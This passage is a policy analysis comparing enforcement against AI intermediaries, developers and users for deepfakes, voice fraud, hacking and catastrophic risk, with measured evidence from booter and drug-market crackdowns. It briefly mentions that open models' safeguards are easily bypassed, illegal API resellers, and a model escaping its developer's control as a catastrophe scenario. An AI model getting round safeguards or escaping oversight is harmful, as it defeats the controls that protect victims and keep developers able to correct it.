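Reasons are useful only if they specify which content broke which rule and who complained. When Apple gave "mean-spirited" as its reason for removing Eyes Up, the developer learned little about what to change. Companies should also disclose removals that follow a government request, after a delay if an investigation requires it. That would make quiet coercion much easier to detect. A victim who complains privately should be able to keep her name out of these disclosures.

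Appealing to the company that cut a customer off won't help much if the company is still under the pressure that led it to do so. These appeals work better for ordinary mistakes, such as when a lawful photo editor fails a badly designed test or a picture is removed after a false complaint. Relay services that get low attestation levels would also benefit from an appeal that phone companies had to answer quickly. For bigger decisions, someone independent would need the power to restore the customer's service.

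A court order gives customers the most protection, because a judge hears evidence before anyone loses a service. If the law had required one in 2015, Dart would have had to prove his case against Backpage. But getting a court order takes too long when a fake nude can spread within hours, and few victims could afford to seek one. Governments should require court orders mainly when they want a host, bank or carrier to cut off a whole customer that also has substantial lawful business. An emergency order could take effect immediately and expire within days unless a judge renewed it after hearing from the customer.

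## How much of the harm moves elsewhere?

In the best-measured cases, cyberattacks for hire and illegal drugs, activity mostly recovered within days or weeks of a crackdown. Nobody seems to have measured this as well for AI tools. The evidence suggests that many occasional users give up when a service becomes harder to find or pay for, while committed users move to another one. People who run an AI model on their own computer are already beyond the reach of most intermediaries.

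### How to measure displacement

To estimate displacement, the share of blocked activity that continues elsewhere, a researcher has to know how much activity the closed service carried and how far total activity fell:

d = 1 − (fall in total activity ÷ activity through the closed service)

If a closed website made 40,000 fake nudes a month and the number made everywhere falls by 10,000, the other 30,000 are being made elsewhere, so displacement is 75%. The researcher has to measure that fall against an estimate of how many would have been made without the closure. If the total would have grown by 10,000 that month, a total that stayed level counts as a fall of 10,000.

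The number of sites or apps removed doesn't appear in this formula. San Francisco's city attorney told Mantzarlis that 11 of the nudify websites he had pursued had shut down, "at least in California". We can't tell from that count how many customers the sites had or where those customers went. Displacement can even raise the number of removals. If a developer returns with a disguised app, or a robocaller moves to a small, weakly policed carrier, the authorities can remove the same people twice and count each removal as a success.

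### Police action against attack-for-hire websites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young people who play online games. Like nudify sites, booters let people without technical skills do harm cheaply.

Booters are also unusually easy to study. Many of their attacks bounce traffic off badly configured computers, so researchers can record the attacks by setting up decoys that look like such computers. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used these records to estimate how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the season and the rising trend. It found five periods when attacks fell well below that level, and matched each to an event.

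| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted | Attacks prevented, in weeks' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| December 2017: a British court sentences a man over the vDOS booter | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| April 2018: police seize Webstresser, the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| October 2018: an American court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
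| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column shows the size of each fall multiplied by its length. By that measure, the FBI's operation prevented about 6% of a year's attacks.

Collier and colleagues give the court little credit for the 40% fall, even though it looks like the biggest success. Other events were disrupting booters at the time, the effect varied greatly between countries, and court cases in general had no consistent effect. Collier and colleagues also looked for falls first and explanations afterwards, so some of the matches could be coincidences.

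Closing the HackForums section had the longest-lasting effect, although it didn't shut down any booters. It removed a place where sellers advertised and customers compared sellers. This is probably the closest parallel to an app store or search engine that stops listing nudify tools.

The FBI's operation closed two of the three largest booters. The third ended up with about 60% of a recovering market, so some customers moved. Booters also appear to have switched to a kind of attack that the decoys couldn't record. From March 2019, the attacks recorded by the decoys levelled off, but the booters' own published totals kept growing. Another study of the operation, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), found a smaller reduction, possibly because it covered only a few months and did not adjust for seasonal variation.

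### The larger crackdown of 2022

In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results in several ways.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Booters that came back under a new address | 25 of 48, half of them within 19 hours |
| Visits to the new addresses | 80–90% below the old level |
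| Attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most |

The third row matters most to victims. It shows a real but temporary benefit, whereas the first row alone suggests the operation failed and the second suggests it was a great success. Even a temporary benefit may overstate the operation's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

The returning booters did not regain their customers, so other sellers or methods must have made up the difference. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived, and new small ones appeared. Suppose the seized booters had accounted for 45% of attacks. A 30% fall in total attacks would mean that a third of their attacks had moved immediately, and the recovery six weeks later would mean that nearly all had moved or that attacks by new customers had replaced them. An estimate of displacement should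 therefore state the date it applies to.

Police tried again in May 2023 and seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, and attacks did not clearly fall. The operators who remained were probably the most determined, and they had learned to prepare replacement addresses faster.

### When drug markets close

Online drug markets have recovered even faster. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) tracked Bitcoin payments through 24 closures of markets on the dark web, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software. Police raided nine markets, the owners of 12 disappeared with their customers' money, and three closed voluntarily. Total trade across all markets recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases.

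Trade recovered even though some users left. The typical user who moved to another market had traded about $3,900 in total, ten times as much as the typical user who didn't move. About two-thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, usually the largest one still open. The true number who moved may be higher, because users who switched to Bitcoin addresses that the researchers couldn't link to their old ones would appear to have quit.

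The share of people who move elsewhere can be much smaller than the share of harm that moves with them. Suppose a nudify site has 100 users. Ninety make one image each and ten make nine each, so each group makes 90 images. If 20% of the occasional users and 90% of the heavy users move after the site closes, only 27% of the users have moved, but they made 55% of the images. Closing the site would still help the victims of the 72 occasional users who stopped, and many of those victims may be the users' classmates or colleagues.

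### Models on private computers

People who switch to an open-weight model mostly stop depending on intermediaries, while those who switch from one website to another still depend on them. Once someone has downloaded the model, usually from a model-sharing site, their computer can generate pictures offline, so no carrier, app store or cloud provider is involved. An intermediary can intervene again only if the person downloads something else or sends the picture to somebody online.

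People who make AI images of child sexual abuse already commonly avoid cloud services. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, describes open-source models as offenders' "tool of choice" in *Harm without limits* (2026). Its analysts have seen offenders warn each other against cloud services such as Grok because these might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban members for trying to use them. Fear of monitoring has therefore kept these people off the cloud but has not stopped them from making images.

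Offenders also share LoRAs, small add-on models used to generate images of particular children. In December 2025, analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including some trained on images of known abuse victims.

The Internet Watch Foundation identified 13 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, when open-source video models became much more widely available. But the charity warns in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that these totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Much of the material stays on private devices or encrypted networks that the charity can't see.

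Displacement from nudify websites is hard to measure because a customer who starts running a model on their own computer disappears from the website's traffic, just like a customer who has stopped making images. Falling traffic can therefore make a crackdown look more successful than it was.

The offenders on these forums have strong reasons to hide, and they help each other with technical problems. Few nudify customers are likely to be as determined, so the charity's evidence doesn't show that a curious teenager would go to the same lengths.

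### Cheap open models and resold access

Open models are a weaker substitute if they are much worse than the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. For cyberattacks, the gap is now small. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap for AI in general at four to eight months.

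If a developer blocks suspicious customers from using a new model's hacking skills, attackers may be able to get similar skills from an open model about half a year later. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix their systems. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. The largest ones need more memory than a home computer has, so some attackers will have to rent machines, but cloud providers would struggle to recognise these attackers.

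Attackers seem to be using these alternatives. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

A reseller of this kind gets access to a company's model and sells it to people who don't want to deal with the company or whom the company would refuse. As with resold cloud computing, the company may not know who the real customers are. But their requests still reach the company's own computers, so it can look for signs of an attack and cut off the account, which it could not do to someone running a downloaded model. Resold access therefore makes the company's monitoring more important.

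The NCSC also said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly all of them. An organisation that fixes its systems is safer whichever model the attacker uses.

### Bots in messaging apps

Messaging apps offer a much easier alternative to a website or app store. Someone can send a photograph to a nudify bot, which is an automated account, and receive an altered one in the chat. The user doesn't have to install another app, and the operator doesn't need a website that a search engine could remove from its results.

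Messaging apps can also provide an audience. In South Korea in 2024, people created and circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes through coordinated networks on Telegram, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. The networks covered more than 200 schools and universities, as well as the military. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Messaging apps can thus reach the same young, casual users whom a store might hope to deter by removing an app.

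Booters used Telegram to tell customers where to find them after police seized their websites. Vu and colleagues found that this only partly worked. Weekly messages in the seized booters' channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 in the two months after the first operation, and customers replied less often. Discord, another messaging service, often banned booters' channels quickly, and those channels attracted far fewer subscribers than the ones on Telegram.

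A bot still depends on the company that runs the messaging app, which can delete the bot and block its operator. That company needs Apple and Google to distribute its app. Moving from app stores to bots therefore changes which intermediary has the most control but, unlike moving to a private model, doesn't remove intermediaries.

### Why small obstacles deter many people

Booter customers were surprisingly easy to put off, given that switching payment methods looks fairly simple. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable.

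Few customers hid their identities either. Vu and colleagues recorded visits to the seized sites and found that about 2% came through public proxies or similar services, and none through the anonymising network Tor. Three-quarters of visitors' internet addresses appeared at only one seized site, which suggests that most people did not try several alternatives.

A warning can also work as an obstacle. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while the number on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began to increase again a few months after the advertisements ended.

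This comparison is more convincing than a before-and-after count, because a worldwide change in booters would probably have affected both countries. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly discouraged new customers, many of whom believed the attacks were more or less legal. Search engines could show similar warnings to people looking for nudify tools, though the warnings would work less well on people who already know they are doing something wrong.

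### Nudify traffic after the crackdowns of 2025

Between May and August 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, MrDeepfakes closed, Meta sued an advertiser, and 47 attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies. Indicator reports that ten of the leading nudify websites still received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The main website of Clothoff, one of the best-known services, received 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

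These figures are discouraging, but they don't prove that the crackdowns achieved nothing, because traffic might have grown faster without them. Clothoff may also have gained customers from services that closed, as the surviving large booter did in 2019. If so, its growth overstates the growth of the whole trade. Lakatos found that some services had shut down but that the trade as a whole had adapted.

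Other surveys can't be reliably combined into a longer trend because they cover different sites and don't all measure the same thing. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* describes an earlier study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that found 21 million visits a month to 31 sites. The institute's 2026 survey found 40 million a month, but it covered 181 sites and counted visitors instead of visits. The choice of sites matters a great deal. The institute's ten busiest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month in the winter after Indicator's count, five times Indicator's total for a different ten sites.

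The trade looks concentrated. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported that one site had 9 million monthly visitors, more than a fifth of the total if few people used several sites. Closing it would probably cause a visible drop. But seizing Webstresser, then the largest booter, reduced attacks for only three weeks. So closing several large sites together and making the rest harder to find would probably have a longer effect.

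Researchers could test this by comparing countries, as Collier and colleagues did with the advertisements. Some nudify sites have blocked British visitors after Ofcom took action, so researchers could compare British and Irish visits to all known nudify sites and bots before and after each block. British users who disguised their location would still distort the result, as would anyone who switched to a private model. Researchers would therefore also need to track how many victims in each country report new images.

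## Does this work better than acting against developers or users?

Acting against intermediaries probably reduces casual misuse more than prosecuting individual users, but no study directly compares the two, or either with duties on developers. Developers have the most control over models that run on their own computers and very little over models that people have already downloaded. Prosecution is slow, but it can reach someone who made a fake nude on a private computer, while intermediaries mostly can't. The approaches also overlap, since police often need intermediaries' records to identify users, and authorities often act against foreign websites through the companies that manage web addresses.

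### The case for acting against developers

When a developer adds a safeguard to a model it hosts, the safeguard applies to everyone who uses that model. App stores have to test hundreds of face-swapping apps one by one, although many of those apps may rent their image models from the same few suppliers. A developer that hosts its own model can also see the photograph and the request to undress the person in it, which a payment firm cannot.

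Only the developer can test a model before release, unless it gives outsiders access. This matters most for dangerous abilities such as helping to build weapons, where waiting for a complaint would be reckless.

Some safeguards would be cheap. For example, a voice-cloning company could ask the speaker to read out a randomly chosen sentence, which would be hard to fake with an old recording. Most of the companies Consumer Reports examined took no basic step of this kind, so a legal duty could probably help.

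### Whom the EU ban binds

The European Union now has such a duty for sexual images. Its ban on AI systems that make them without consent has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, along with a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material.

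The ban applies to "providers", who put an AI system on the EU market or into service there, and "deployers", who use one in their work.

| Party | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Company offering a tool intended to make these images | Yes |
| Company offering a general image tool | Yes, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it, without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable safeguards |
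| Business using an AI tool | Only if it uses the tool for this purpose |
| Person using an AI tool privately | Apparently not, because the AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use |
| App store, host, search engine or payment firm | Generally not, for tools that other companies provide |

The second row matters most because it covers the careless developers behind many face-swapping apps. They can comply by training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering the images it generates or removing nude images from the training data. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider must also correct misuse that people report.

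The ban covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity, so, like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it leaves out much of what Grok produced in January 2026.

Open-source releases are not exempt from the ban, but a developer only has to respond to misuse as far as is reasonable given how it released the system. The developer can add a filter to the next version but can't change the copies already on people's computers. The ban applies to AI "systems", and the AI Act treats a model on its own as only a component of a system. It's unclear whether someone who shares a LoRA add-on for imitating a real person is providing a system.

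*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A nudify company with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, which it might treat as a business expense.

Nobody can have measured the ban's effect after a few days. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, says lawmakers rushed the ban and should have used the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. That's a reasonable complaint about the process, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the ban will work.

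The bigger difficulty is reaching the operators. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. It found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Eight, all women, appeared in fake sexual images that were still online. The search also found 22 members whose biographies or portraits appeared on "gateway" pages beside a link to a nudify tool.

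Most of the 200 sites were small, and many were registered or hosted outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues conclude that the EU should extend the ban to gateway sites and place duties on app stores, payment firms, hosts and the companies that register web addresses. Their search took place in September, before the ban applied, and it measured how many politicians were exposed, not which kind of enforcement works. It still shows why fining the operator may not be enough. EU product-safety law already lets authorities ask online services to restrict access to a site as a last resort, so enforcing this developer duty against a foreign company may still depend on intermediaries.

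American laws of this kind also face a constitutional obstacle. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it on First Amendment grounds. Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt and has no sympathy for nudify apps, thinks the law is badly drafted and far too broad. A narrower law that accepts reasonable safeguards, as the EU's does, would probably be easier to defend.

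### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California and New York regulate developers for a different reason, the risk of a catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

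The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model they release. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

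New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours.

These laws cover things that no intermediary can observe. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. A cloud provider could see that such a model was running but not what it was able to do.

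However, neither law requires a model to pass a safety test or lets the state stop a release. A developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it has mostly complied. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the main duties. Neither law addresses ordinary nudify apps or cloned voices.

The 10^26 threshold has the same weakness here as in cloud reporting, because most of 2026's Claude models may fall outside the duties that apply to each new model.

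### Suing operators and seizing their websites

A company that runs a nudify site often stands between a model's developer and its users. Suing these operators seems fairer than pressing their suppliers, because the operators built the service and profit from the abuse. A successful suit can also stop one company's whole business without affecting anyone else's.

San Francisco's city attorney began suing operators of nudify sites in August 2024. One of them, Briver, agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites. But many operators are hard even to notify of a lawsuit. In 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind Clothoff, which was registered in the British Virgin Islands and apparently run from Belarus.

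Prosecutors have had faster results by seizing web addresses. In June 2026 American authorities used the TAKE IT DOWN Act to seize CFAKE.com, which published fake nudes of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names* describes the seizure as part of an international operation. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* reports that Italian authorities had alerted the Americans to the site, and that French police arrested a man in Nice who had allegedly helped to run it. This is about the best result that action against an operator can achieve, but it took the authorities of three countries.

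In September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized the addresses of 12 more sites. They showed 1,200 people without their consent (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The investigation began with one victim's complaint (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). Prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced the seizures. Bragg said the people who host such content were a good place to start.

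A seizure of this kind targets the operator but works through an intermediary. American authorities can seize a .com address, for example, no matter where the operator lives, by serving a warrant on Verisign, the American company that runs the registry. The operator may still have the pictures and can reopen under another address, as many attack-for-hire websites did within a day.

Search engines can also keep showing traces of a seized site. Shultz and colleagues found Google results from CFAKE for ten members of the European Parliament more than three months after the site's seizure. The links no longer led to the pictures, but someone searching for a politician's name would still see that a site had claimed to have sexual fakes of her. Nobody appears to have measured whether either round of seizures reduced the number of new deepfakes.

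### The case for acting against users

The user is usually the person who chose to do the harm. Punishing a man for publishing fake nudes of a colleague leaves everyone else free to edit photographs and doesn't require a company to inspect its customers' work. It can also work against someone who used a free model offline, if a victim sees the picture and police find out who made it.

The case of James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, shows why other approaches may fail. He used AI-generated images to harass at least six women, and threatened to send fakes to their families unless they gave him real nude pictures. Prosecutors said he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had used over 100 web-based models, Beck reports. Even if ten developers had blocked him, he would have had plenty of others to use.

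But his case shows the limits of prosecution. He admitted to local police in early 2025 that he had sent the first images, and they charged him with minor offences. He continued the harassment after his release and after a second set of charges in April. It ended only after more women came forward in June and the FBI took over, according to Cole. Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026) reported that he pleaded guilty in April 2026.

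Strahler's 15-year sentence also covered cyberstalking and producing obscene material showing child sexual abuse, to which he had pleaded guilty. For publishing a deepfake alone, the Act allows at most two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child.

### How many users face charges

Beck found charges against only three people under the Act by July 2026, 14 months after it became law. One was Strahler. The other two, a 51-year-old man from New Jersey and a 20-year-old man from Texas, were charged in May. Their pages on adult sites had received more than 3.6 million views in total, and the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that they posted thousands of images and videos. The FBI identified the New Jersey man by matching his profile picture to driving-licence records, a method that wouldn't work on anyone who took basic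 precautions.

State prosecutors may bring other cases. All 50 states have laws on intimate images, but many don't cover images made with AI, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. There seems to be no national count of state prosecutions for AI-made images.

Even so, three federal defendants is a tiny number compared with the 40 million monthly visitors to commercial nudify sites. Most of those visitors may never have published a picture, so they may not have committed the federal offence. But if one in 10,000 people who published a sexual deepfake received the full two-year sentence, the average prison time across everyone who published one would be less than two hours.

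Other countries show how much depends on the police.

| Place and period | Offences counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of Britain, January 2019 to July 2022 | 13,860 intimate-image offences recorded by 24 police forces | About 4% led to a charge or summons |
| South Korea, November 2024 to October 2025 | 4,413 online sexual offences, including 1,553 involving deepfakes | Police solved 3,411, or 77% |

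The British figures, which the charity Refuge obtained, mostly predate AI deepfakes. They also count charges, whereas the Korean police count cases in which they identified a suspect, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But South Korea made a much greater effort. After the Telegram scandal of 2024, it raised the maximum sentences, made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, and ran a year-long crackdown.

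It isn't clear that this deterred people. Korean police recorded 1,202 deepfake cases in 2024 and 1,553 in the year from November 2024. Publicity and better policing probably led more victims to come forward, so offences could have fallen even as recorded cases rose. Most of those arrested in 2024 were teenagers, and long prison sentences are a poor way to deal with cruelty by a 14-year-old.

Research on deterrence generally finds that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. In the attack-for-hire evidence, court cases had no consistent effect, which also gives little reason to rely on sentences. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity on the deepfake forums they followed did not fall after publishing a deepfake became a federal crime, although their study ended before anyone was convicted under the Act.

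Fraud is even harder to police. In November 2026 a Florida man received 47 months in prison for a cryptocurrency scheme that used AI to imitate a popular streamer's voice, according to the Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). His victims lost about $260,000, so prosecutors would need more than 3,400 cases of that size to account for the $893 million that Americans reported losing to AI-related scams in 2025. Many of the callers are also in countries that won't extradite them.

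Police capacity is a problem even when the offender is in the same country as the victim. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2022 that fraud made up 41% of crime against individuals, yet only about 1% of police staff investigated it.

Intermediaries can raise the chance of catching a user. According to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, X's own reports alerted the authorities to some of the people arrested for making child sexual abuse material with Grok. In South Korea, police arrested the leader of a large Telegram abuse ring in January 2025 after Telegram supplied information about him, which police said the company had not done before. A duty to keep records and answer police requests may therefore help more than a longer maximum sentence.

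### Making banks, carriers and platforms share fraud losses

Some governments now make several intermediaries pay when a customer loses money to fraud, instead of looking for a single responsible party. This could work well against AI-voiced scams, because the bank has a reason to question a strange payment whether the voice on the phone was real or cloned.

| | Singapore | Australia | United Kingdom |
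|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Shared Responsibility Framework, from December 2024 | Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025 | Mandatory reimbursement, from October 2024 |
| Who may have to pay | Bank first, then phone company | Banks, phone companies and online platforms | The victim's bank and the recipient's bank, half each |
| When they pay | When they failed to carry out a listed duty | When they broke their duties under the scheme | In nearly all cases, up to £85,000 per claim |
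| Losses before | S$522 million in the first half of 2024 | A$3.1 billion in 2022 | £460 million in 2023 |
| Losses after | S$456 million in the first half of 2025 | No full year under the scheme yet | £258 million in the first half of 2025 |

Singapore's loss figure covers all scams, but its scheme covers only one kind of phishing, in which a fraudster uses a fake website or message to steal someone's login details and then empties the account. A bank must, for example, wait 12 hours before letting a newly registered device make risky transactions, and send alerts about outgoing payments. A phone company must block texts from unregistered senders and filter out known malicious links. The bank pays if it failed in its duties, the phone company pays if only the phone company failed, and the customer bears the loss if neither did.

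This negligence rule gives firms a clear list of duties. But it doesn't cover cases where victims made the payments themselves, for instance after a caller posed as an official, and these made up about four-fifths of Singapore's scam cases in 2024. It therefore wouldn't help most people deceived by a cloned voice. The rule also can't be credited with much of the 13% fall in total losses, which came while police and banks were introducing several other measures.

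Britain's scheme is closer to strict liability, and it covers the cases Singapore leaves out. If a customer is tricked into sending money to another British account, the two banks must normally split the refund, unless the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly careless. This gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money.

British victims get more of their money back. Banks returned about two-thirds of these losses in 2023, and 88% of the losses covered by the new rules in the scheme's first nine months. But losses have not clearly fallen. They fell slightly to £451 million in 2024, then rose 12% year on year in the first half of 2025. The number of cases fell over the same period, so banks may be stopping many small frauds while criminals concentrate on larger ones. Losses might also have grown faster without the scheme.

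Neither phone companies nor online platforms contribute to these refunds. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, about 70% of cases in 2024 began online and 16% with a call or text. A platform can therefore earn money from a fraudster's advertisement and leave the banks to pay the refunds.

Australia's law tries to fix this by including platforms, with penalties that can exceed A$50 million. It is too early to judge the law's effect, because the duties apply only after the government designates each industry and sets detailed rules for it. Australian scam losses fell to A$2.0 billion in 2024, about a third less than in 2022, before Parliament passed the law. During that time, a new National Anti-Scam Centre was helping banks, carriers and platforms share information. The threat of legislation may have encouraged them to cooperate, but sharing information seems to have reduced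 losses considerably before anyone had to pay compensation.

The three countries' figures don't separate scams that use AI voices from other scams. The schemes are still promising for voice fraud, because a fraudster can change carriers or cloning tools more easily than he can avoid the banking system. Britain's rules don't cover payments sent abroad or made in cryptocurrency, so fraudsters may shift to those.

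### Which layer can see and stop each harm

No study appears to compare action against developers, intermediaries and users for any of the five harms below. The closest work, by Collier and colleagues, compared court cases, website seizures and warnings in the market for attack-for-hire websites, which did not depend on AI. There are no cases of catastrophe to compare. The table therefore gives judgments based on what each party can observe and control.

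| Harm | Who can see it | Who can stop it | How easily wrongdoers avoid this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice fraud | The bank sees an unusual payment. Carriers see numbers and calling patterns, but can't tell that a voice is fake. | The bank can delay the payment, and carriers can refuse calls from bad sources. | Changing carriers or cloning tools is easy. Avoiding every bank is harder, though cryptocurrency helps. |
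| Sexual deepfakes | The app or site sees the photograph and the request. Stores can find out by testing, and platforms usually learn from victims. | Developers can filter images. Stores, hosts and payment firms can cut off those who don't. | Casual users often give up. Committed users can run a free model, and then only police can act. |
| AI-assisted hacking | A developer can see suspicious requests to a model it hosts. Cloud providers see little. | The developer can close the account, and possible victims can fix their systems. | Easy, because open models are only months behind. |
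| Foreign training of powerful models | Cloud providers and chip sellers see very large orders, but not always the real customer. | They can refuse the order. | Hard at the largest scale, but front companies, smuggling and Chinese chips all help. |
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | The developer can test the model and monitor its use. Outsiders see only what it shares. | The developer can withhold the model, restrict it or shut it down. | Hard while the model stays on the developer's computers. Almost nobody can stop copies after a leak or open release. |

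Intermediaries look like the best enforcement target for voice fraud and for training by foreign customers. Voice fraud involves too many anonymous callers for police to pursue them all, but nearly all of the callers need to move money. Large training runs involve very few customers, so a cloud provider can investigate each one. American officials could instead act against the foreign developer, but they have little direct power over it.

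For sexual deepfakes, the best approach depends on the product. A company with a badly filtered photo editor can fix it, so a duty like the EU's makes sense as a first step, with app stores checking whether developers comply. The operator of a dedicated nudify site doesn't intend to comply, so authorities will usually do better to go to its suppliers. Prosecution makes most sense for people like Strahler, who harass particular victims and will use any tool they can find.

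Cutting off a hacker's account is worth doing, but it mostly gives software companies and other organisations time to make the security improvements they need. Those organisations are outside the chain from developer to user.

For catastrophic risks, developers are the right place to start, because the danger may arise before a model reaches any customer. But a developer under commercial pressure may test too little or interpret the results generously, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly rely on developers' own reports. Cloud providers could independently check how much computing power a developer uses. They could also cut off that power in an emergency, unless the developer owns its data centres, as Google does.
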